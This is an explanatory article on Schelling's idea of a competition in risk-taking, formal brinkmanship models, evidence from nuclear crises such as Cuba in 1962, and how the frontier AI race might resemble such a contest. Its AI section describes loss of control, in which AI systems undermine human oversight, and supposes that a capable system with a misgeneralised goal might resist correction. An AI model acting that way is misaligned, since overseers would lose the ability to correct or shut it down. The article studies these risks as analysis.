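# Frontier AI racing as a competition in risk-taking

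## What is a competition in risk-taking?

A competition in risk-taking is a contest in which rivals' moves increase a danger they all face, and the side willing to bear more of it for longer gets its way. The idea comes from the study of nuclear strategy, and mostly from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to explain how the United States and the Soviet Union could put pressure on each other with weapons that neither dared to use. He named such contests in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter on the manipulation of risk. The description may also fit the rivalry among the companies and governments behind frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time), if each advance raises the chance of a catastrophe for everyone.

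### Threats that nobody would carry out

Suppose a nuclear power tells another to leave a disputed city or face an all-out war that would destroy them both. If the rival refuses, the first power gains nothing by starting the war, and the rival can foresee this, so the threat should fail. Yet nuclear powers have kept challenging each other's interests, including in crises over Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, writing in *International Security*, trace the theory of brinkmanship to this puzzle. In that theory, the outcome depends less on power or interests than on the balance of resolve, meaning how much risk of disaster each side will accept before it concedes.

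A government can try to escape the problem by giving up its own freedom to choose. Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) gives the example in *The Strategy of Conflict* of American troops in Europe, who were meant to convince Moscow that a war there would involve the United States whether Washington wanted it or not. A government that can't commit itself this way might instead warn that it *may* respond. Such a warning is usually worse than useless, because it shows that the government can still choose not to act and invites the opponent to guess what it will do. If the government then doesn't respond, it confirms any suspicion that it wouldn't.

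Schelling's solution was what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener creates a situation in which disaster might follow, and the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". Chance here includes false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, a misreading of the other side's intentions, and an ally who acts alone. It also includes the ordinary disorder of government, since a cabinet's decision in a crisis can depend on who happens to be in the room or whether somebody has finished a particular study. Small errors of this kind can do more harm once forces are on alert and each side suspects that the other may strike first. A state that provokes a crisis therefore raises the probability of war even when both leaderships are doing their best to avoid it.

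His most everyday example has two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the second has a reason to row. This works because the boat is now less steady and neither person knows exactly how much rocking it can take, so nobody has to believe that the person rocking it wants to drown.

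A government cannot expect to frighten anyone merely by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone a little less sure of keeping control, such as sending more troops, introducing a new kind of weapon or taking on a headstrong ally. The threat is credible only if the government making it really runs the risk.

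A risk of war is much easier to accept than war itself. Schelling compares threatening certain war with threatening a one-in-twenty chance of war. If the opponent has misjudged the situation or cannot stop in time, a government that threatened certain war must either fight or lose its credibility. A government that threatened a one-in-twenty chance can carry out its threat, with odds of nineteen to one that war will not follow. But a smaller risk also frightens the opponent less, so the government making the threat has to find a level of risk that it can tolerate and the opponent cannot.

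### A slope, and how it differs from a game of chicken

Schelling rejected the common picture of the brink of war as the edge of a cliff, because standing close to a sharp, visible edge adds no danger. A person can stand safely an inch from the drop, look down and decide whether to jump. Someone tied to that person by a rope has little to fear, because jumping would still be a deliberate act of suicide.

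Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that grows steeper towards a chasm. The ground is uneven, and anyone standing on it may slip however hard they try not to. Neither the climbers nor the onlookers can tell how great the risk is at a given spot, or how much another few steps would add. If two climbers are roped together, one can put both in real danger by walking a little further down, without wanting to fall. *Brinkmanship*, in this sense, means deliberately creating a risk that both sides recognise and neither fully controls, in order to make the other side give way.

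The slope also affects what anyone can learn from surviving a crisis. Suppose a government provokes a crisis that it believes carries a one-in-twenty chance of war, and no war follows. The peaceful ending is poor evidence that the risk was imaginary, because peace was the likely outcome even if the estimate was right. Schelling remarks that a person who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe.

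Brinkmanship is easy to confuse with the game of chicken, but it leaves disaster partly to chance. In textbook chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each chooses whether to swerve or go straight, and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver likes best to go straight while the other swerves, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and likes a crash least. They are certain to crash if both go straight and certain not to if either swerves. A driver's threat to go straight at any cost therefore has the same weakness as a threat of all-out war, and the way to win is to make swerving visibly impossible, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. In brinkmanship, a side can take a small step that raises the risk of disaster, watch the other's reaction, and then take another or withdraw. Two rivals who are careful at every step may still end in disaster. Real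 confrontations mix the two, since a state may both make it impossible for itself to back down and let the danger grow. The difference matters for any comparison with AI because it separates a catastrophe that somebody chooses from one that people allow to become more likely.

### Stopping an action and forcing one

A threat can aim to keep a rival from doing something, which is deterrence, or to make a rival do something, including stopping what it has already begun, for which Schelling coined the word "compellence". The two differ in timing and in who has to move first. *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the 1966 book, explains that a state that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait, preferably for ever, leaving the rival to decide whether to walk into it. A state that wants to compel must usually start something unpleasant and keep it up until the rival acts. It needs a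 deadline, because without one the rival can keep putting off compliance. It also has to make clear how much it wants, since "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves open how far.

Compellence also depends heavily on assurances. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that standing still will prevent the shot. With a deterrent threat, this assurance is confirmed each day that the rival stays behind the line and nobody fires. A compellent demand is harder to trust because a rival told to move back a mile has to believe that a demand for a second mile will not follow. Schelling adds an example from his own household, where he sometimes used a vague threat of anger to keep one child in order. The threat stopped working when another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already," since good behaviour could no longer prevent the punishment.

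Shared risk can serve both purposes. For compellence, Schelling imagines a small black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and an unlucky number sets off total war. The box's owner shows the Russians that nobody can switch it off until they meet the owner's demand. A moderate chance per spin works better than a high one because the danger begins at once and the Russians need time to comply. Schelling suggests 1 per cent a week for a risk of this kind, which would add up to nearly 10 per cent if the other side held out for ten weeks.

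In a less fanciful version, a European country with a modest nuclear force wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. Attacking the Soviet Union would be suicidal, so Moscow would ignore a threat to do so. Instead, the country sends over one missile a day, each carrying a nuclear warhead set off by a random device. Some may explode over empty land, some over cities, or the defenders may shoot them all down. The damage puts some pressure on Moscow, but most of the pressure comes from the growing chance that both governments will lose control of the exchange. The weaker side could not win the resulting war, but it may be more willing than the stronger side to keep risking it.

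The black box is an ideal case because its owner can no longer stop it. In most confrontations, either side can end the danger by conceding. Starting the danger therefore does not settle the dispute, since the rival may hold firm in the hope that whoever started it will give in first. Schelling calls this a war of nerves. It turns a one-sided threat into a competition in which both sides remain in danger while each waits for the other to concede.

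### What the theory requires

Schelling's argument rests on four conditions, which he works into his examples without setting them out as a list.

1. The disaster would hurt both sides. They need not suffer equally, but if only the rival stood to lose, the threatener could simply promise to inflict the harm and would need no help from chance.
2. The risk rises by steps. Each side must be able to add some danger and see whether the other yields. If the only choice lay between complete safety and certain ruin, the original problem of the unbelievable threat would return.
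3. Neither side fully controls the outcome. A rival who is sure that the threatener can and will stop in time has nothing to fear.
4. A concession ends the danger, or cuts it sharply, and does so soon. In Schelling's words a compellent action must be one "that can be stopped or reversed when the enemy complies". If the risk stays as high after one side gives way, giving way has bought no safety.

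All four concern the nature of the danger, not anyone's motives. Brinkmanship also requires a motive, because it is a tactic. But Schelling noticed that such a threat can also arise unplanned, as a by-product of precautions that governments take for other reasons. A state that puts its forces on alert only to protect them may still frighten its rival. Two rivals can therefore share a risk, and feel pressure from it, before either has thought of using it to bargain.

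### The rivalry over frontier AI

In the AI case, both companies and governments are rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and a group of developers in China compete for the technical lead. The American and Chinese governments compete too, and can fund the work, restrict it or try to slow the other country down. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) trace how Washington came to talk of a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to acquire AI able to match people at most mental work. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI, wins. Such talk reflects the belief that the first country to acquire AI this capable could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate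 every rival.

The two levels affect each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down for safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views. The Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, replied that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported that Chinese experts saw little difference between the two positions and took both as attempts to hold China back.

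The United States and China may not be racing for the same thing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. In public, at least, Beijing does not behave as if it were trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that limits on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, asked how real the race was as the two presidents prepared to continue their AI talks in Shenzhen. These doubts are reasonable but may not last, because Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if American talk of a race takes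 hold.

The danger at issue is *loss of control*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for such models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which might include a failure inside a single company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively handing over control and AI systems actively undermining it. All three definitions involve AI acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. At its worst, loss of control would be a shared catastrophe, harming every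 rival no matter which one caused it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, humans could lose control of AI systems only if the systems had the ability to undermine that control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The tendency need not involve malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but not afterwards. A far more capable system with this kind of fault might resist correction, because correction would interfere with the goal it had learned. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some think extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that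 monitoring will catch the problem early.

Racing could make all three ingredients more common. More capable systems arrive sooner, and companies under competitive pressure have reason to deploy them before testing is finished. Rendall and colleagues add that a race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people mean them to have) and draws money and people away from it. Racing also discourages rivals from sharing safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may end up deciding for everyone.

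Fear of losing can also change how much danger seems acceptable. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains an earlier version of this idea, in which military leaders estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control over AI weapons. Both cases are imagined, and neither is evidence that any official has made such a calculation. But in these cases the AI race most closely resembles Schelling's competition in risk-taking, because the rivals see the shared danger and continue anyway.

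Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disputed the link between racing and danger in 2024. He argued that the United States should race hard *because* of the risk, since a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, while one with a rival close behind cannot. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue instead that the critical moment would be the worst time to be in a race. They reason that AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the current administration does.

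## How does such a contest unfold, and who gives way?

Schelling's theory explains why a shared risk can put pressure on a rival. Turning the theory into a game with numbers helps show how long each side will hold out and which one will yield. Most models of this kind start from the *critical risk*, the probability of disaster at which a side is indifferent between holding out and conceding.

### The most risk a side will bear

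A contest can end for a side in victory, concession or disaster. Call the value of winning W, the value of conceding L and the value of disaster −D. Suppose that a side is certain to win if it holds out and no disaster comes first, and let p be the total chance of disaster along the way. Holding out is then worth, on average, (1 − p)W − pD, and a side should do it for as long as this exceeds L. The two are equal when

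p* = (W − L) / (W + D)

and p* is the critical risk. The political scientist Robert Powell built many of the formal models of brinkmanship. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, derives the same formula and calls the result a state's resolve.

Suppose two sides both value winning at 1 and conceding at 0. If one values disaster at −9, its critical risk is 1/10, or 10 per cent. If the other values disaster at −4, its critical risk is 1/5, or 20 per cent. But the first side's critical risk would also be 20 per cent, or 2/10, if it dreaded defeat enough to value conceding at −1. Someone who watches a government hold out therefore can't tell whether it has little fear of disaster or strongly fears losing.

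A high critical risk does not mean that a government likes danger. In the model, no government is eager to raise the risk, but one may hate doing so and still do it because it hates backing down more. Powell complains that critics have treated signs of frightened, cautious leaders as evidence against the theory.

The danger in a real contest builds up over time. The *hazard* is the chance of disaster in the next round, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard of 2 per cent a round, the total chance of disaster over n rounds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 9.6 per cent after five rounds, 11.4 per cent after six, 19.9 per cent after eleven and 21.5 per cent after twelve. So at the outset, the side with a limit of 10 per cent would accept at most five rounds in return for certain victory, and the side with a limit of 20 per cent would accept at most eleven.

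Those limits apply to a plan made at the start. A side that has survived five rounds should base its next choice only on the danger still ahead. If it has good reason to think the rival will quit after one more round, it can win by running another 2 per cent risk, so it should stay in. A side can therefore end up running a total risk that it would have refused at the start. If each rival believes the other is about to give way, both can go far down Schelling's slope by steps that seem sensible at the time.

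### When each side knows the other's limit

Suppose both sides know that one has a limit of 10 per cent and the other a limit of 20. Powell argues that no crisis will then occur. The less resolute side knows that the other will push further, so if it contested the issue, it would risk disaster and still lose. It therefore concedes at once or never makes the challenge. The two need not know the exact limits, as long as both know who is more resolute.

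Weaker here means less resolute, which may have little to do with military strength. Powell applies the argument to a small nuclear state whose government is fighting for its survival. That government will usually accept more risk to stay in power than the United States will accept to remove it, so he concludes that nuclear weapons would deter the United States from trying to overthrow it, despite having a far stronger military.

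If this is right, a clear difference in resolve can settle a dispute without a visible contest, and crises happen only when neither side can tell who would hold out longer.

### Why uncertainty makes both sides climb

Resolve depends on how leaders privately value winning, losing and surviving, so a rival can only estimate it. If each side thinks it is probably the more resolute, each may escalate, expecting the other to back down. When neither does, each learns that its opponent is more resolute than it had thought. Eventually one side backs down because it decides that the danger has become too great and its chance of winning too small.

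This is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side waits for the other to quit while holding out harms both. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) similarly treats the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time.

In Powell's 2003 model, each side decides only how high to let the risk rise before it quits. He compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side that bids more wins, unless disaster comes first. The danger stops rising when the lower bidder drops out, so the winner runs only the risk that the loser was prepared to run. The loser of an ordinary auction pays nothing, but the loser here has faced the same chance of destruction as the winner, so a side that expects to lose has good reason not to bid at all.

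When the outcome is uncertain, bidding a little more makes the rival more likely to quit first, but it also makes disaster more likely to strike before the rival quits. Each side raises its bid until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger. In Powell's main example, each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent. A side whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. Its risk is so much lower because resolve, or critical risk, measures the most risk a side would accept for *certain* victory, while a higher bid in an uncertain contest only somewhat improves its chance of winning.

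The 1.5 per cent figure deserves little weight by itself. Powell describes his numbers as suggestive, and he assumed a particular pattern of beliefs partly because it allows an exact solution. The more important result is how the danger changes as one side comes to seem tougher. While that side seems very weak, the balance of resolve is clear and the danger is low. As it seems more resolved, the balance becomes harder to judge and the danger grows. Once it seems clearly tougher than its rival, the danger falls again, because the rival is now the one likely to yield.

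Each side gains from looking resolute, whatever its real limit. In this model, a rival that believes its opponent is resolute bids less, and the opponent can exploit this by bidding a little more.

### Why the more resolute side can still lose

Powell's earlier models follow a crisis move by move. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) models a crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves under uncertainty, and *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) makes each side unsure of the other's resolve. Powell developed the approach in his 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, whose chapter *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* covers contests in which states compete by taking risks.

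In the first version of the book's model, a challenger decides whether to dispute the status quo. If it does, the defender can submit or take a step towards the brink, which carries some chance of disaster. If both survive, the challenger faces a similar choice. The longest possible crisis in this version ends with the defender submitting after each side has taken two steps. Neither side knows the other's resolve, so each estimates it as a probability and revises the estimate after every move. An equilibrium is a set of plans and beliefs in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan, and each side's beliefs fit what it has seen the other do.

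Powell thought the results of these models fit poorly with the usual picture of a contest of resolve. In 1987 he found that the side with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and that some states are more likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolute. In 1988 he found that greater resolve can make a state less likely to win and can leave it worse off on average.

A much simpler game than Powell's shows how this could happen. At the start of each round, each side decides whether to concede. If neither does, both face a 2 per cent hazard and then decide again. Winning is worth 1 and conceding 0, as before. A side that stays for one more round gains 1 if the rival concedes now, and otherwise runs a 2 per cent risk of losing D. It breaks even when the chance that the rival will concede is 0.02D/(1 + 0.02D). That chance is about 15 per cent for the side with D = 9 and about 7 per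 cent for the more resolute side, with D = 4.

The more resolute side can justify staying with a smaller chance that its rival will concede, but it may also believe that the chance is smaller. If it puts the chance at only 5 per cent, it should quit. A less resolute rival that sees a 20 per cent chance of its opponent conceding should stay, and so wins. Each side acts on its estimate of the other, and their true limits affect the result only through those choices.

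The same thing can happen without any mistake. Suppose neither side can predict the other's next move, and each concedes just often enough to keep the other undecided. The more resolute side, with D = 4, then has to concede 15 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the 7 per cent required of the side with D = 9. This is an equilibrium of the little game even if both sides know each other's values exactly. Powell's claim that the less resolute side gives way at once must therefore depend on both sides expecting the more resolute one to hold firm, as well as on the two limits.

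Kenkel and Schram (2024) looked for results that hold across many bargaining games, without assuming a particular sequence of moves. They found that in what they call contests of nerves, more resolved actors broadly take greater risks and do better. This need not contradict Powell's reversals. If a side becomes more resolute and its rival doesn't notice, the rival behaves as before, and the extra willingness to hold out can only help. If the rival does notice, it may change its own behaviour, and in some games that change outweighs the advantage. Resolve usually helps, but it is a poor basis for predicting who will win a particular crisis.

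Powell found in a 1988 paper that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. For example, a government that wrongly believes it is much weaker than its opponent may be ready to concede. If it learns that the two sides are evenly matched, it has a reason to resist, and a dispute that would have ended quietly can become dangerous.

### What a bluff costs

Because looking tough is an advantage, every government has a reason to exaggerate how much risk it will accept. As Schelling saw, a government has to actually raise the risk of disaster to be believed. In a fuller version of Powell's 2003 model, a state first decides whether to resist at all. If it does, the rival learns that the state's resolve is above some minimum and raises its estimate.

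But an irresolute side may take the step too, hoping that the other will back down before the next one. *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, another chapter of the 1990 book, removes the limit on the number of steps to study longer crises. Powell found that as a crisis continues, both sides generally become less likely to escalate, and each grows more confident that the other is resolute. If both are irresolute, their beliefs about each other therefore become less accurate over time.

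Bluffing in this contest is more dangerous than in poker, where players can lose only money. When two governments bluff, both take steps that could end in disaster, and each step is equally dangerous whether or not the government intends to take another. Unlike someone making a false statement, a bluffing government takes a real risk and conceals how soon it will stop taking more.

### Faster danger and bigger steps

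The economist Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986 that a crisis in which the danger grows faster need not end in disaster more often, a result he called the neutrality of escalation. As Powell explains it, both sides make up for the faster-growing danger by dropping out sooner. They care about how much risk they run, not how long they take to run it, so the total risk stays the same.

The little game gives nearly the same answer. Suppose two sides each count disaster as a loss of 9, and each concedes just often enough to keep the other undecided. If the hazard is 1 per cent a round, the contest lasts about five dangerous rounds on average and has about a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Doubling the hazard to 2 per cent cuts the average to about two and a half rounds, but the chance of disaster stays close to 5 per cent.

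The speed of a crisis makes no difference to its overall danger only if the sides see the danger grow and can quit in time. If they underestimate the hazard, or can't stop as soon as they want to, a faster crisis will be more dangerous. Powell also points out that the sides in his version can choose only when to stop, not how fast the danger grows. He left that second choice out because it would make the mathematics far harder.

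Step size matters when a side cannot stop partway through a step. If the smallest possible step carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster, the side with a limit of 10 per cent will not take it even if victory is certain to follow, while the side with a limit of 20 per cent might. Large steps can therefore drive out the less resolute side at the start. If the smallest step carries a 2 per cent risk, both sides can begin, and each can hope that one more step will be enough.

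Small steps are therefore not necessarily safer. *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (Powell, 1989) studies a related form of pressure, in which states inflict limited damage to make the threat of further punishment believable. States in that model tend to prefer smaller, less destructive attacks, but having such options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. The result doesn't carry over directly to brinkmanship, which works through the risk of unlimited war, but it suggests that competitors may make a move more often if it is mild enough to seem acceptable.

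### Military power and protection

In all these models, the military balance hardly matters. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, concedes that this is largely an assumption, and that it fits some crises badly. Leaders have sometimes faced a trade-off, because using more force improved their position on the ground but also made events more likely to get out of control. Powell therefore built this trade-off into the model. In the model, a challenger uses less military power the more likely it is that the balance of resolve favours the defender.

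The 2015 model also helps explain what strategists call the *stability–instability paradox*. When using more force raises the risk of nuclear war more sharply, fighting becomes less likely at high levels of violence but more likely at lower levels. For example, a state that would not dare send an army across a border might still send raiders.

Other work studies the use of force short of nuclear war. *Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that a challenger needs a limited conventional option that can succeed militarily without crossing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Such an option puts pressure on the rival while limiting the added risk. Kenkel and Schram found that a side with more resolve may choose less risky measures when its resolve also makes it readier to compete at these lower levels. The danger a government creates may therefore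 be a poor measure of its resolve.

Protection also changes the contest, because it reduces the damage that the protected side would suffer in a disaster. Powell analysed this for missile defence in a 2003 article. If a defence removes a share e of the expected damage, D in the formula becomes (1 − e)D. A side with W = 1, L = 0 and D = 9 starts with a critical risk of 10 per cent. A defence that halves the damage raises this to about 18 per cent, and one that prevents nine-tenths of it raises it to about 53 per cent. The protected side will stand up to its rival more often and hold out longer, and the rival becomes more likely to back down.

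Yet a defence may also make the protected side more likely to be attacked. Powell considers the United States facing a small nuclear state that it believes to be very resolute. Without a defence, the balance of resolve clearly favours the small state, and the United States seldom pushes hard. A partial defence makes the balance less clear, so both may think it worth holding out. In his examples, the chance of a nuclear attack rises as the defence improves, and does not fall below its original level until the defence is almost flawless. Even the chance that a weapon hits the United States rises at first, although the defence stops some weapons.

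Powell's result assumes that American leaders know how well their defence works, rather than overestimating it. On average they gain from having it, because they get their way more often, but they also press crises harder, which raises the risk of nuclear attack.

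## Did nuclear crises work this way?

If brinkmanship explains any crisis, it should explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Neither superpower wanted a nuclear war, and the danger grew for nearly two weeks until the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and in mid-October an American spy plane photographed the launch sites. President John F. Kennedy considered bombing the sites or invading the island but chose to begin with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. On 22 October he publicly demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. A blockade could stop new deliveries but not remove missiles already in Cuba. In the brinkmanship reading that Pauly and McDermott set out, the blockade put pressure on Moscow by making it more likely that somebody would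 open fire.

The two leaders chose some of the danger. Khrushchev had sent the missiles. Kennedy put warships in the path of Soviet vessels, placed American nuclear forces on high alert and kept spy planes flying over Cuba. Other dangers grew out of these decisions without either man ordering them. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The same day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace after its pilot got lost. The American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, as was standard during an alert. The United States had also hastily set up radars to watch for missiles from the south, which were prone to false alarms.

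During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to signal to Soviet submarines that they should surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the US Navy forced up one submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The closest call may have come on 27 October aboard another submarine, B-59. Crew member Vadim Orlov later wrote that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to assemble the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, calls this part of Orlov's account controversial. Vasily Arkhipov, another officer on board, described the night at a Moscow conference in 1997, and the Archive thinks his account implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have used the weapon.

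Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive says that Arkhipov calmed the captain by pointing out that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. Two other officers would also have had to confirm an order to fire. The Americans had made their signals easier to mistake for an attack. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the nearest destroyer, recalled that his crew disliked being limited to practice charges, which only made noise, and added hand grenades packed in toilet-roll tubes.

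The torpedo made the crisis more dangerous but put no pressure on Kennedy to concede, because he did not know about it. The lost U-2 could have more influence because both governments knew about it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces might have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly offered a promise not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Washington kept the second promise secret, so for years the public saw the outcome as a Soviet retreat rather than a trade. Khrushchev still gave up more, and did so publicly. That fits the claim that he was less willing than Kennedy to bear the danger. It also fits ordinary bargaining, in which Washington badly wanted the missiles gone and gave Moscow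 something in return for removing them.

### Counting crises and threats

One crisis can't show whether the more resolute side usually wins. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, therefore assembled data on 52 nuclear crisis dyads. Each dyad pairs one state with one opponent, so the Cuban crisis counts twice, once for the United States and once for the Soviet Union. States with nuclear superiority over their opponents were more likely to win. The result held after Kroenig controlled for conventional military strength and for how states get into nuclear crises. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect who wins.

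Kroenig explains the advantage through brinkmanship. A state with the stronger arsenal can hope to destroy more of its enemy's weapons before the enemy uses them, so it expects to suffer less in a war. This lowers D in the formula for critical risk and makes the state more willing to hold out. Pauly and McDermott compare this strategy to a climber who tries to cut the rope tying him to another climber before pushing that climber off the cliff. The knife may be too blunt, or the other climber may see it and act first.

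A study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann in the same issue of *International Organization* pointed the other way. They examined 210 compellent threats, meaning demands backed by a threat of force, made between 1918 and 2001. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book that grew out of this work, reports that nuclear-armed states got their way 20 per cent of the time and states without nuclear weapons 32 per cent. Even when only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16 per cent of the time. Nuclear states had ten successes in all, which implies about 50 threats. That is too few to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but the figures give no sign that they help.

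The researchers disagree partly because they asked different questions. Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and asked which side won, so a state could win by keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states with and without nuclear weapons and asked whether a demand for change worked. A bigger arsenal could help in a confrontation between nuclear powers even if having an arsenal seldom helps a state extract concessions.

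Whether a crisis counts as a successful challenge also depends on which state is labeled the challenger. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, an exchange among scholars about Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley uses the Cuban crisis to question how researchers decide this. If the challenger was the United States, which demanded that the missiles leave, the threat succeeded, but if it was the Soviet Union, which had upset the existing balance by sending them, the challenge failed.

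A harder problem is that states choose which threats to make. Suppose a strong state demands a whole province, a weak one demands a border village, and each succeeds half the time. Their equal success rates hide how much more the strong state gained. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have neglected this kind of selection. When states can see a crisis coming, the clearly weaker side tends to stay out, as in Powell's models. Those that remain are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. When a threat takes the target by surprise, the target has no chance to stay out, so a large nuclear advantage should matter more. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

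Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev also directly challenged Kroenig's result in *Survivability Not Superiority*, which re-examined it, emphasizing whether a state's weapons could survive an attack rather than who had more. Kroenig's 52 dyads are also less evidence than they seem, because they include both sides of the same crisis, and one side's victory is usually the other's defeat.

Neither data set measures how much danger each side deliberately created, which is the most important measurement for testing brinkmanship. A state can win in either without having raised the risk at all. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, observes that states making demands have rarely added an explicit nuclear threat. Another chapter, *Brinkmanship Busts*, describes nine cases in which governments openly brandished nuclear weapons and still failed. These failures count against the idea that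 nuclear threats are an easy way to win, but they can't refute the theory by themselves, since a competition in risk-taking has a loser as well as a winner. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) doubt that one theory could fit all these cases, because they think nuclear crises follow different logics. That would explain why studies have variously found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one.

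### Chance when people make the decisions

Schelling based nuclear threats on chance because no sensible leader would choose a nuclear war. But if leaders keep the final decision, the threats look empty again. Powell argued in 1985 that such a threat relied on one particular irrational act, which was too implausible for the threat to leave anything to chance.

Pauly and McDermott reply that people make irrational choices often enough for the risk to be real. They accept that leaders usually still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. After a mid-air collision, or even an accidental nuclear explosion, a nuclear war begins only if somebody decides to respond with nuclear weapons. They redraw Schelling's slope as a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips will probably land on a ledge, perhaps injured but still able to choose between climbing back and jumping further. The danger comes from not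 knowing what a frightened or furious person will choose.

In their account, accidents are one source of chance and a leader's loss of self-control is another, whether through panic, a wish for revenge or a mistaken belief that the enemy is about to attack. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. A government that tries to frighten its rival may instead anger it and make it willing to accept more risk.

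Leaders can also lose control of other people. A commander may act without permission, or an ally may ignore an agreement. In 1757 the French general besieging Fort William Henry in North America warned its British defenders that he might be unable to restrain his indigenous allies once the bombardment began. The British held out for another week and then surrendered in return for safe passage. Some of the general's allies, who had expected plunder as their only pay, attacked the departing column and caused dozens of casualties. The general's weak control over his allies had helped him threaten the British, but it also prevented him from keeping his promise of safe passage.

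Leaders tend to overestimate their own control of events and to see the other side as more united than it is. A leader with both habits might mistake an unauthorised shot, such as the one that brought down the U-2 over Cuba, for a deliberate message from the enemy. Pauly and McDermott want more checks on individual judgement, including a rule that a second person must agree at every step in the chain of decision, which is close to the rule that applied on B-59.

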